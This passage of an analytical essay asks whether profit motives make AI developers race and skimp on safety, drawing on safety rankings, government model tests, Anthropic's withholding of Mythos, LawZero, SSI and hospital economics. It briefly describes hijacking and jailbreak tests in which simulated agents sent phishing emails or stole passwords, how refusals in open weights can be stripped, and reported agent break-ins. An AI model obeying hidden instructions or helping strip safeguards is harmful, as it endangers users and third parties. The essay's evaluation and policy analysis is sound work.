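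This comparison can't show that DeepSeek would have been more careful if it had shareholders, since Mistral has investors and scored even lower. The reviewers also thought that all three Chinese scores mostly reflected China's regulations, not the companies' own efforts. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), credited binding Chinese rules on incident reporting and content labels with making Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects. Whether a developer reports incidents may therefore depend more on its government than on its owners.

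Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of the others on outside testing, but their arrangements have weaknesses. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their testers. OpenAI disclosed that many of its staff had been using its model for some time before outsiders finished testing it. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to test whether its current flagship model helps people cause serious harm. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral.

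The rankings also depend on what their authors value. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. It also scores whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. That may be sensible, but it would give a nonprofit points for being a nonprofit, so this indicator can't help establish whether nonprofits behave more carefully.

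SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Institute rates Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. They judged only what developers had promised, and developers may break their promises. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

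The transparency scores weaken the idea that profit makes developers secretive. IBM scored 95, the highest score since the index began, and the three most open companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may insist on knowing more about what they are buying. Wan and colleagues found that the average score fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, so this pressure from customers evidently doesn't affect every developer.

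### State laboratories and nonprofits

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, came third of the twelve developers in Stelling and colleagues' ranking. Only Anthropic did better on governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. But SaferAI had helped G42 write its safety framework, so the high score is poor evidence that state-linked developers are careful without outside help. G42 also has private investors, including Microsoft.

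The Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon models, is a clearer example because the government runs it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it promised to publish a safety framework, but it had not done so when SaferAI finished its assessment in late 2025. Mistral and Zhipu had made the same promise and had not kept it either.

The state-run Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more. In July 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into three zones:

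1. In the green zone, a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
2. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
3. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

The laboratory then tested models from several developers for seven kinds of danger, including hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and the ability to copy themselves. It found none in the red zone, but put most in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. The content tests that Chinese chatbots must pass largely omit these dangers, so the laboratory went well beyond what the law required.

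However, the laboratory wrote the framework as guidance for developers in general. The framework is not among the twelve company policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is also not publicly known whether the laboratory has ever held back one of its own models under these rules.

Nonprofit and university projects publish a different kind of safety documentation. Ai2 reports how well its OLMo models refuse harmful requests in tests. It also warns users that the models have had only limited safety training and that no filter checks their answers. The Swiss universities that built Apertus tested it for bias, toxic language and harmful answers, and published the documents that European law requires. They also provide a filter that users can apply to the model's answers to remove personal information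 that people have asked to have deleted.

None of the three rankings covers OLMo or Apertus. Both would probably score higher than most companies on transparency, because they publish their training data and code, which the largest companies mostly keep secret. But they would probably score badly in SaferAI's ranking, because neither has a framework for catastrophic dangers.

### Government tests of Chinese models

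CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests the models themselves, which avoids the problem of relying on company documents. In September 2025 it published results for three DeepSeek models, all from the years when DeepSeek had no outside investors. It tried two kinds of attack on the most secure of them, R1-0528:

- **Hijacking** hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey such instructions. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or stole passwords.
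- **Jailbreaking** words a request so as to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI isn't neutral, since its work is meant to support American leadership in AI. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But the gap on jailbreaks is too large for a biased choice of tests to be the only cause, and CAISI has since published more favourable results for another Chinese developer.

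CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested Zhipu's newest model that summer. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. It was much less careful when the request didn't sound malicious. It never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

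By then Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong, so the developer with public shareholders had the stronger safeguards. But GLM-5.2 came out a year after R1-0528, and developers had learned a lot about resisting attacks in that time. A fairer comparison would use DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) measured that model's ability and cost but published no results for its safeguards.

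Moonshot also has private investors. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a joint British and American test that July, the safeguards on the company's Kimi K3 model did not stop it from attempting attacks. The model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Kimi K3 was therefore less capable of hacking than those models, but its public version did less to prevent hacking.

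### When anyone can remove the safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't filter requests, ban users or fix weaknesses in the copies that people download. Someone with a copy can retrain the model on examples of obedient answers, or find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to suppress it. CAISI's tests therefore show only how easily people can misuse open-weight models through clever wording.

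This puts most of the burden on what a developer does before release. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, a team from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested one approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons in the first place:

1. They searched the training text for terms linked to dangerous biology, then used a small AI model to decide which of the flagged documents to remove.
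2. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and others on all of it.
3. They compared the models on questions about dangerous biology and on general ability.
4. They attacked the filtered models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on the dangerous questions and about as well as the other models on everything else. They also withstood the attack more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so the computing it needs is a poor reason not to do it. But the method has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool.

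This is careful work by a nonprofit and a government institute, and anyone can use the result. But the team experimented on small models, so it didn't have to decide whether to weaken a product customers were waiting for.

Moonshot had to make that decision in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biological weapons because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model.

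The removal may not have driven away many customers, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises the model for coding, 3D modelling and financial research. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to growing concern about AI-powered attacks, which could have led to restrictions on open models. Still, Moonshot accepted a lower score on a published test while competing to lead the open-weight rankings, which is more than DeepSeek is known to have done. Someone outside Moonshot also needs to check the reduction. The updates that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had listed by early December include one on a newer Zhipu model but none on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

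### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

The best-known case of commercial restraint is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

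Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. So Anthropic had good reason for caution, even if some of the publicity was overdone.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay also helped Anthropic commercially by winning it attention and goodwill from organisations that might become large customers, and a wave of attacks using its model could have cost the company far more than two months of revenue.

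Anthropic kept Mythos from most users but let its rivals know what was possible. This restricted release did little to slow the race and may have sped it up. Liang reportedly decided to seek investors because of Mythos, and South Korea cited it when announcing a much larger budget for its own model.

The clearest cases of non-commercial developers holding back a model are from 2019. OpenAI, then still under its nonprofit's control, delayed the release of the full GPT-2, and Connor Leahy kept his copy of the model private. The US government was behind some later restrictions, such as those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's managers seem to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on their own.

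By the time Anthropic held back Mythos, it had already weakened its promise to pause. Its earlier framework committed it to pause on its own if it couldn't control a dangerous model, but the version it published in February 2026 committed it only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from such promises. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

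A policy that loosens when rivals are careless is a written example of a multipolar trap. It permits companies to drop a test to keep up, though it doesn't prove that any of these companies has done so. SaferAI's 34% rating for Anthropic applies to the older, stricter version. Most non-commercial developers never promised to pause, so the fact that they haven't weakened such a promise isn't evidence that they are more careful.

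### How much caution does a weak model need?

The Future of Life Institute chooses companies for its ranking mainly by how capable their models are, which excludes Ai2, EleutherAI, the Swiss universities and nearly every national programme. This is reasonable for a ranking of dangerous developers. If a model can't carry out the first steps of a cyberattack, a detailed plan to stop it from breaking into company networks wouldn't make anyone safer. Ai2's short safety documents may suit its models better than Anthropic's long ones suit Mythos.

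DeepSeek can't fully rely on this excuse. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as possibly able to help a novice make biological weapons and had added special safeguards. DeepSeek probably faced the question of whether V4 Pro, whose weights it published, could give the same help, but by June 2026 it had not published a framework explaining how it would answer.

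Incident reports are even harder to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several cases in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers, but there is no comparable public list for state laboratories or volunteer projects. Those developers may have had fewer incidents because they run fewer powerful agents and have fewer users, but they may also be watching less closely. Outsiders do not know how much government laboratories test in private, or whether they have cancelled a model without announcing it.

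Better data on safeguards may come soon. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Testers could give OLMo and Apertus the same questions as Claude without needing documents from their developers. They could then compare the models' safeguards directly, but not how hard each developer looked for dangers before release.

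## Can these cases separate profit from other causes of racing?

These cases can show that some developers race without shareholders, but not how much difference shareholders make. To measure that, researchers would need to compare developers that differ only in who may keep any profit, and no such developers exist.

### What a fair test would need

Suppose two laboratories, Larch and Birch, each have $10 billion, equally good researchers and a model within a month of the frontier. A coin toss makes Larch a nonprofit and Birch a for-profit company. Then a third laboratory releases a much better model. To catch up, Birch cuts six weeks of testing and Larch cuts one week. The five-week difference is an estimate of how much extra testing Birch cut because of the profit motive. The difference could still be due to chance, so a careful researcher would want dozens of such pairs.

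The coin toss matters because founders would otherwise pick the legal form that suited their plans. Real founders do pick, and real developers also differ in many other ways. Each of these differences is a confound, which means that it could explain the result instead of profit:

1. Non-commercial developers often depend on companies for money and staff. CoreWeave had commercial reasons for lending EleutherAI its chips, so a volunteer project can end up serving a company's rivalry.
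2. Poverty can look like restraint. OpenEuroLLM can't afford a frontier training run, so nobody knows whether its members would choose one if they could.
3. Followers face different choices from leaders. BLOOM's builders already knew from GPT-3 that a model of that size would work, and they could not be first however fast they went.
4. Governments have national rivals. South Korea's science ministry raised its spending after Anthropic previewed Mythos, but it was worried about national security, which a charity might not care about.
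5. Some developers believe they can build AGI, and others hardly think about it. Liang Wenfeng has made AGI DeepSeek's main goal. A founder with the same belief and a stronger interest in profit might have bought just as many chips.
6. Founders choose a legal form for strategic reasons. Greg Brockman was already planning a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, while it was still a nonprofit.
7. There are very few cases. Only OpenAI and DeepSeek tried for years to reach AGI without outside shareholders and then took them on. If every developer had an even chance of racing whatever its legal form, both would race a quarter of the time.

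A lack of money probably makes non-commercial developers seem less inclined to race than they would be with more funding, while national rivalry makes some of them seem more inclined to race than an ordinary charity would be. There is no reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel out.

### Who could reach the frontier without seeking profit?

The table sorts some of the developers by whether they seek profit and whether they have the means to build one of the world's most capable models.

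| | Able to reach the frontier | Not able to reach it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks profit | OpenAI now, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Mistral, Motif |
| Doesn't seek profit | **Nearly empty.** DeepSeek before 2026 comes closest. | EleutherAI, OpenEuroLLM, Ai2, the Swiss universities |

DeepSeek is a poor fit for its cell because it was always a private company and its best models were a few months behind the frontier. OpenAI was arguably at the frontier of language models when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, but it adopted a capped-profit structure a month later. Abu Dhabi's government could have afforded to build a frontier model but chose to build smaller ones.

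Comparing Anthropic with Ai2 is little help in isolating the effect of profit, because they differ so much in money. Motif and OpenEuroLLM are better matched. Motif, which is a company, concentrated much more on building the strongest model it could than OpenEuroLLM did. This fits the owner-motive version of the anti-capitalist account. But Motif was also trying to win South Korea's contest, so its owners' desire for profit may not have been the main reason for this focus.

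The cell is also nearly empty because developers leave it when they take on investors. Suppose ten nonprofits start work on AI, and five of them want to build AGI before anyone else. Those five find that donors can't pay for it, so they take on investors. Their wish to race came before the investors, much as it did at OpenAI. But someone who looks at the field a few years later will see five nonprofits that aren't racing and five companies that are, and may conclude that investors make developers race. A survey of today's nonprofits would therefore make the profit motive look more important than it is.

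### LawZero and Safe Superintelligence

The laboratories LawZero and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) come a little closer to a matched pair. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, launched LawZero as a nonprofit in June 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former research head, co-founded SSI a year earlier, and its founders and investors own it. Both men are famous for their work on neural networks and wanted to work away from market pressure, and neither laboratory sells anything.

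LawZero is building "Scientist AI", which is meant to make predictions without goals of its own and to act as a check on other AI systems. The Logic reports that Bengio considers this safer than what commercial developers are building as they pursue superintelligence. In July 2026, LawZero announced a mathematical argument for the system's safety in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

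LawZero had little money at first, having raised just over US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million, roughly six times as much. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and set up computing in Canada with two data centre companies, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

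LawZero has said it is a nonprofit in order to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Two governments may now supply most of its budget, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised it for strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". Solomon could later ask for faster results to keep up with other countries. There is no public sign yet that LawZero has changed its plans because of a rival. But it isn't trying to build the most capable AI agents, so this is weak evidence that nonprofits trying to build them wouldn't race.

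SSI wants to build superintelligence. On its website, it promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead (Fortune, 2025), which commits it to speed but not to racing other developers. At its launch, the founders said that their investors and business model suited this goal and that "product cycles" would not distract them (Fortune, 2024).

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. He liked the idea of staying out of it until SSI was ready. He gave two reasons why SSI might release something sooner, neither of which involves a rival. Superintelligence might take longer to build than he hoped, and people find it hard to understand powerful AI until they see it. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal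 itself".

It was unclear whether SSI could reach the frontier. Sutskever argued that its $3 billion compared better with other companies' funding than it seemed, because those companies spend much of their money on serving customers. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

SSI has since become much richer. On 27 July 2026 it announced a "substantial" investment from the chip maker Nvidia, which would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) puts SSI's valuation at $32 billion. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and the total SSI has raised at $7 billion. SSI's explanation, that its research was now "worth scaling", again mentions no rival.

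Globes also reports an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. That August, one investor said SSI would launch its first model within days. But SSI had released no model or paper by 14 November, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026).

SSI's long silence shows that investors don't always force a laboratory to rush out a product. But it doesn't rule out the owner-motive version, because investors may be waiting for an enormous return. SSI could also be racing in private, since outsiders can't see whether it has rescheduled a training run or dropped a safety test in response to Anthropic or OpenAI.

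The two laboratories also differ too much for a fair comparison. SSI has raised more than 20 times as much money as LawZero, even if the governments pay the full C$300 million, and it wants to build a different kind of AI. Neither is fully independent of the AI industry. On the day of SSI's deal, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to it. SSI has to compete for staff, and it lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

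### How economists tested hospitals

Economists have better data on hospitals. The United States has thousands of hospitals, and nonprofit, for-profit and public ones often treat similar patients in the same city.

In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), the economist Mark Duggan studied what happened when California changed how it paid hospitals. His design had three parts:

1. At the start of the 1990s, California began paying extra to hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients. This made patients on Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for the poor, much more profitable for those hospitals.
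2. All three kinds of hospital faced the new rules at the same time, and none had changed its legal form to prepare for them.
3. Duggan compared which patients each kind took on afterwards and what happened to the extra money.

Nonprofit hospitals responded about as strongly as for-profit ones. Both took on more Medi-Cal patients, many of whom would otherwise have gone to public hospitals, and left most uninsured patients to those hospitals. The nonprofits largely added the extra money to their savings instead of spending it on care for the poor.

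Public hospitals responded much less. Local governments cut their own support by roughly as much as the hospitals gained, so the hospitals had little reason to seek the new payments. Duggan concluded that the important difference was between public and private hospitals, and that nonprofits were no more altruistic than for-profits.

This is a much fairer test than anyone has run on AI developers, and it counts against the idea that removing owners is enough to change an organisation's behaviour. But Duggan measured how hospitals responded to money, not to rivals. He came closer to studying rivalry in a follow-up, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), which found that nonprofits with many for-profit hospitals nearby responded more strongly to the new payments than nonprofits with few. Similarly, in the race model, a careful leader has to cut its precautions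 if the company trailing it is willing to cut its own.

Other economists have studied a "medical arms race", in which hospitals compete by buying equipment. Until the 1980s, American insurers mostly paid whatever treatment had cost, so a hospital gained little by keeping its costs down. It could offer the newest machines and specialised units to attract doctors, who brought their patients. If two neighbouring hospitals each bought a machine they could have shared, patients and insurers paid for both.

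James Robinson and Harold Luft looked for this effect in *The Impact of Hospital Market Structure on Patient Volume, Average Length of Stay, and the Cost of Care* (1985). Using data from 1972, they found that hospitals with more competitors nearby had higher costs per patient. Their later study of 1982 data found that costs per admission were about 26% higher at hospitals with more than ten neighbours within 15 miles than at hospitals with none. Most American hospitals were nonprofit or public, so owners' desire for profit is unlikely to be the main explanation.

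Later researchers disagreed about how much of this was a race. Dranove, Shanley and Simon pointed out in *Is Hospital Competition Wasteful?* (1992) that large cities have both more hospitals and more patients who need rare treatments. Once they accounted for market size, competition explained little of the supply of specialised services.

The effect of competition also changed when payment rules changed. From 1983, Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, paid hospitals a fixed price for each type of case, and private insurers began to bargain over prices. Zwanziger and Melnick (1988) found that hospital costs in California then rose more slowly in competitive areas than elsewhere. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), Kessler and McClellan found that by the 1990s competition led to lower spending and better survival among older heart-attack patients.

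Hospitals with the same legal forms competed in costly ways under one set of payment rules and in more useful ways under another. This suggests that what customers and funders reward may matter more in AI than who owns a developer. If large customers bought only from developers that passed strict outside tests, competition could push developers to do more testing.

The analogy with hospitals has limits. A hospital that loses patients to a neighbour one year can win them back the next, whereas some AI developers think that whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead for good. Racing could also do wider harm in AI, because a badly tested system could hurt people far away, while an unnecessary scanner wastes money. Economists can compare hundreds of separate hospital markets because hospitals mostly serve one area, but frontier AI developers all compete in roughly the same market.

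### Tests that researchers could run on AI

One feasible design compares a developer before and after it changes its organizational form with another that keeps the same form over that period. Suppose a developer called Larch tests its models for 20 weeks as a nonprofit and for 8 weeks after it takes on investors. Over the same years, testing at Birch, which is a company throughout, falls from 16 weeks to 9. Birch's 7-week drop happened without a change of form, perhaps because the whole field sped up, so only 5 weeks of Larch's 12-week drop could be due to its new form.

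Even those 5 weeks might have another cause. Larch may have taken on investors because it had already decided to go faster. A researcher could check this by seeing whether testing began to shrink before the investors arrived. OpenAI was racing for staff years before it had investors, so its change of form in 2019 can't have started that race. Its restructuring in October 2025 is even less useful for separating profit from other causes, because OpenAI already had investors and its safety committee's powers became a formal condition at the same time.

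A second design compares how different developers react to the same event, much as Duggan did. ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and the preview of Mythos each surprised nearly the whole field. A researcher could do it like this:

1. List all the developers that were active just before the event, including small ones, and note who may keep each one's surplus.
2. Record each developer's published budget, release dates and planned safety tests from before the event.
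3. Count the changes over a fixed period, such as six months, and note any that the developer attributed to a rival.
4. Compare developers that had similar amounts of money and were about equally far from the frontier.

The list of developers to compare has to be drawn up before checking which ones reacted, because people remember those that did. After the Mythos preview, a founder-owned company (DeepSeek) and a government (South Korea) both reportedly decided to spend much more, which suggests that a developer doesn't need outside shareholders to react this way. But nobody has counted the non-commercial developers that didn't change their plans.

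A developer may also react to a rival's progress because it has learned something, rather than because it fears losing. India's reaction to R1, for example, may have been mostly to DeepSeek's low costs. Comparing events might help separate the two causes. DeepSeek published R1's weights and much of its method, so other developers could learn a lot from it. Anthropic kept Mythos private, so they learned mainly that a rival was further ahead than they had thought. A developer that reacts more strongly to an event like Mythos than to one like R1 is more likely to be racing.

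Three events and 15 developers would give 45 observations, but these would provide much less evidence than 45 separate cases because the developers watch each other. Some would be reacting to Google's response rather than to ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT also threatened Google's search business but posed no such threat to a university.

Only an experiment can assign people a profit motive at random. Fernández Domingos and Han's race game could be rerun with a random half of the players keeping their winnings and the other half earning the same amount for a charity. If both groups were equally likely to choose the unsafe move after falling behind, personal gain would look less important. The stakes would be tiny, though, and people who play for a charity for an hour may behave differently from people who have spent ten years building one.

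### Every test takes place in a market

These designs test the owner-motive version better than the market-pressure version. Under the market-pressure version, nonprofits will behave like companies if both depend on the same market. The hospital studies have the same weakness, because nonprofit hospitals compete for doctors and have to cover their costs.

Researchers could still compare developers under more and less market pressure. If market pressure causes racing, a laboratory with ten years of guaranteed public money should race less than one that has to persuade donors to renew their funding every year. If both reacted equally strongly to a rival, that would count against the market-pressure explanation. LawZero might eventually help with this comparison, depending on how firmly Canada and Germany have committed their money.

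Developers under less market pressure still face some, so even a good comparison couldn't show how developers would behave in an economy without capitalists. The Soviet Union's weapons programmes are the nearest historical evidence, but the Soviet Union was competing with capitalist countries, and it feared invasion more than losing an export industry.
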